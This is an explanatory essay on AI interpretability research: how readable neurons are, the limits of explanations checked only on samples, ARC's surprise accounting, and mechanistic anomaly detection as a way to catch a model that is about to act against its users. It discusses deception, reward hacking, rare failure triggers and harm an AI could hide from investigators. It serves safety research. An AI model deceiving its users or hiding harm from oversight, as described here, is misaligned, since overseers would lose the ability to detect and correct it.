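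Researchers at Anthropic studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model toward "John" in two otherwise dissimilar contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the writer of the Gospel of John. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

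Not everyone accepts that the networks are "clean". inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, which concerns how many functions a neuron has, and inneratom-ai plans to test that claim separately. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting little superposition in the neurons but some in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

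### Explanations that rest on samples

Nearly all of this evidence comes from running models on samples of text, so it can miss the same failures that testing misses. If a model has a loss of 2 per token, a rise of 2.9% is about 0.06. In the earlier example, a failure on one token in a million raised the loss by 0.00001, about 6,000 times less. The experiment by Tigges and colleagues therefore can't show whether the weak activations they removed matter for rare failures.

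In their results, a model also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens did. This is a success for the descriptions, and it shows that the largest activation observed in a sample may not be an upper limit.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) rule against assuming that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior also applies to explanations of internal mechanisms. ARC's staff account gives the example of a neuron in layer 6 whose activation correlates with that of a neuron in layer 8 on 100 samples. The rule forbids inferring from those samples that the two are correlated in general. Most interpretability research does make such inferences, which is reasonable because it could hardly proceed without them. But an explanation checked only on samples remains uncertain for other inputs, and it provides no guarantee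 without a statistical bound or a derivation from the weights.

Interpretability researchers also assume things they haven't checked. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a well-known circuit in which one neuron detects curves and passes the signal to a later curve detector. The explanation would fail if another neuron canceled the signal, but researchers assume none does because nobody has pointed one out. ARC wants to make this kind of reasoning explicit and quantitative. For the small transformers in the work on compact proofs, ARC wrote an explanation that approximates the leftover errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

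### Simple neurons in complicated combinations

According to the staff account, deception, like other thinking, depends on how a network's parts interact. This is why it calls inspecting neurons one by one for signs of danger an "extremely bad" way to decide that a network is safe, even if most neurons have one job. It calls for parts that are both simple and unable to coordinate, which it interprets as independent of each other.

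In the 20-bit network, each bit could come from a neuron with a clear and harmless label, such as "the text mentions a date". We couldn't tell from the 20 labels what happens when all of these neurons fire together. Unexplained neurons also matter more for combinations, because if 3% of neurons are unexplained, a mechanism built from 20 random neurons has a 54% chance of avoiding all of them. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token form about 41 billion pairs.

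*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives an example of parts that behave differently together than they do separately. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behavior. Hewitt trained two vectors so that each steered a model toward its own task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, the experiment shows that such combinations are possible, but not that they are common.

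Readable neurons are still useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses them to detect harmful text in open models, where they generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models, and they helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. An estimator might also benefit, since quantities with one clear role should be easier to track, but it would still need to account for how those quantities depend on one another.

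### Surprise accounting

People can find an explanation satisfying even when it leaves out the part that matters. ARC proposes testing an explanation's completeness with surprise accounting, the method behind the 40-bit total for the smallest AlgZoo network. It adds two numbers measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin flip. The first number measures the coincidences the explanation points out, and the second measures how surprising the behavior remains once we know them.

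ARC's example is a circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. The circuit has two trees of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two trees.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
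| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the second row, an OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 results carries log₂(1/0.75) bits of surprise, or about 0.415. In the last row, one half of the circuit is always the opposite of the other, and "A or not A" is always true, so nothing remains to explain. ARC built the circuit by drawing one half at random and negating it to get the other, so ARC expects that no better explanation exists.

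The method differs from looking for the shortest program with the same behavior. That program would ignore its inputs and return TRUE, which wouldn't explain why this particular circuit returns TRUE on every input.

One weakness is that the bit counts depend on what we considered likely beforehand. The OR gate adds one bit only if we considered AND and OR equally likely, and ARC acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose these probabilities.

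Rare failures are another problem because ARC expects to estimate the total surprise by sampling in practice. Suppose the 20-bit network has 100 input bits. Stating which 20 matter, and which value each must have to trigger a failure, takes about 89 bits. Each unexplained failure adds only 20 bits, so describing the trigger lowers the total only after four or five failures have appeared, which takes four or five million samples. ARC suggests adjusting a general explanation afterward to concentrate on the rare event, and says it has considered other measures for events too rare to sample.

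### Mechanistic anomaly detection

An explanation of a model's normal behavior could also help detect abnormal behavior. Filan (2023), in an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as looking for strange events inside a network, in the hope of catching a model that has behaved well so far but is about to act against its users. The detector would learn why the model normally gets good results and flag any good-looking result that has a different cause. In an earlier overview of its research, ARC called this its most promising approach for distinguishing between different mechanisms behind an output.

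In the 20-bit network, the failure neuron would never activate during training, so its first activation would trigger the alarm even if nobody had seen a failure before. But a detector that relied on novelty alone would raise too many false alarms. If a network had a million neurons that each fired independently on one input in a million, about 63% of inputs would activate at least one of them, nearly always harmlessly. The detector would have to distinguish a harmful new mechanism from an ordinary rare one.

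The 2026 staff account says that the method, if it worked, would solve both deception and reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in its tests, but that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". Many at ARC remain optimistic about the idea, though they have mostly set it aside while they work on explaining why models perform well.

### Harm that depends on facts outside the model

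Each method so far assumes a definition of failure. The commenter on *Returning to ARC* who doubts that computation can reveal alignment argues that defining failure is the harder part. For example, to judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, we would have to know the purpose of the request, what the manager was mistaken about, and how it affected other people. The commenter says that a computation can be simplified in endless ways, and that the weights don't determine which simplification separates acceptable from unacceptable behavior.

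Suppose the failure neuron in the 20-bit network makes an assistant delete a file. With the same weights, the probability of harm is about one in a billion if users wanted the deletion in 999 of 1,000 such cases, and one in a million if they never wanted it.

The commenter accepts that explanations could support narrower guarantees, such as that a system never reads forbidden data or takes an irreversible step without confirmation. Christiano, answering another reader, suggests a broader use for the estimator, which is to estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. The investigators would judge what counts as harm, so nobody would have to list every harmful act in advance. This estimate would miss any harm that an AI could hide from the investigation. To cover hidden harm, Christiano wants to define harm by the causes of what people observe instead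 of by the observations, but concedes that the ideas for doing so are far from complete.
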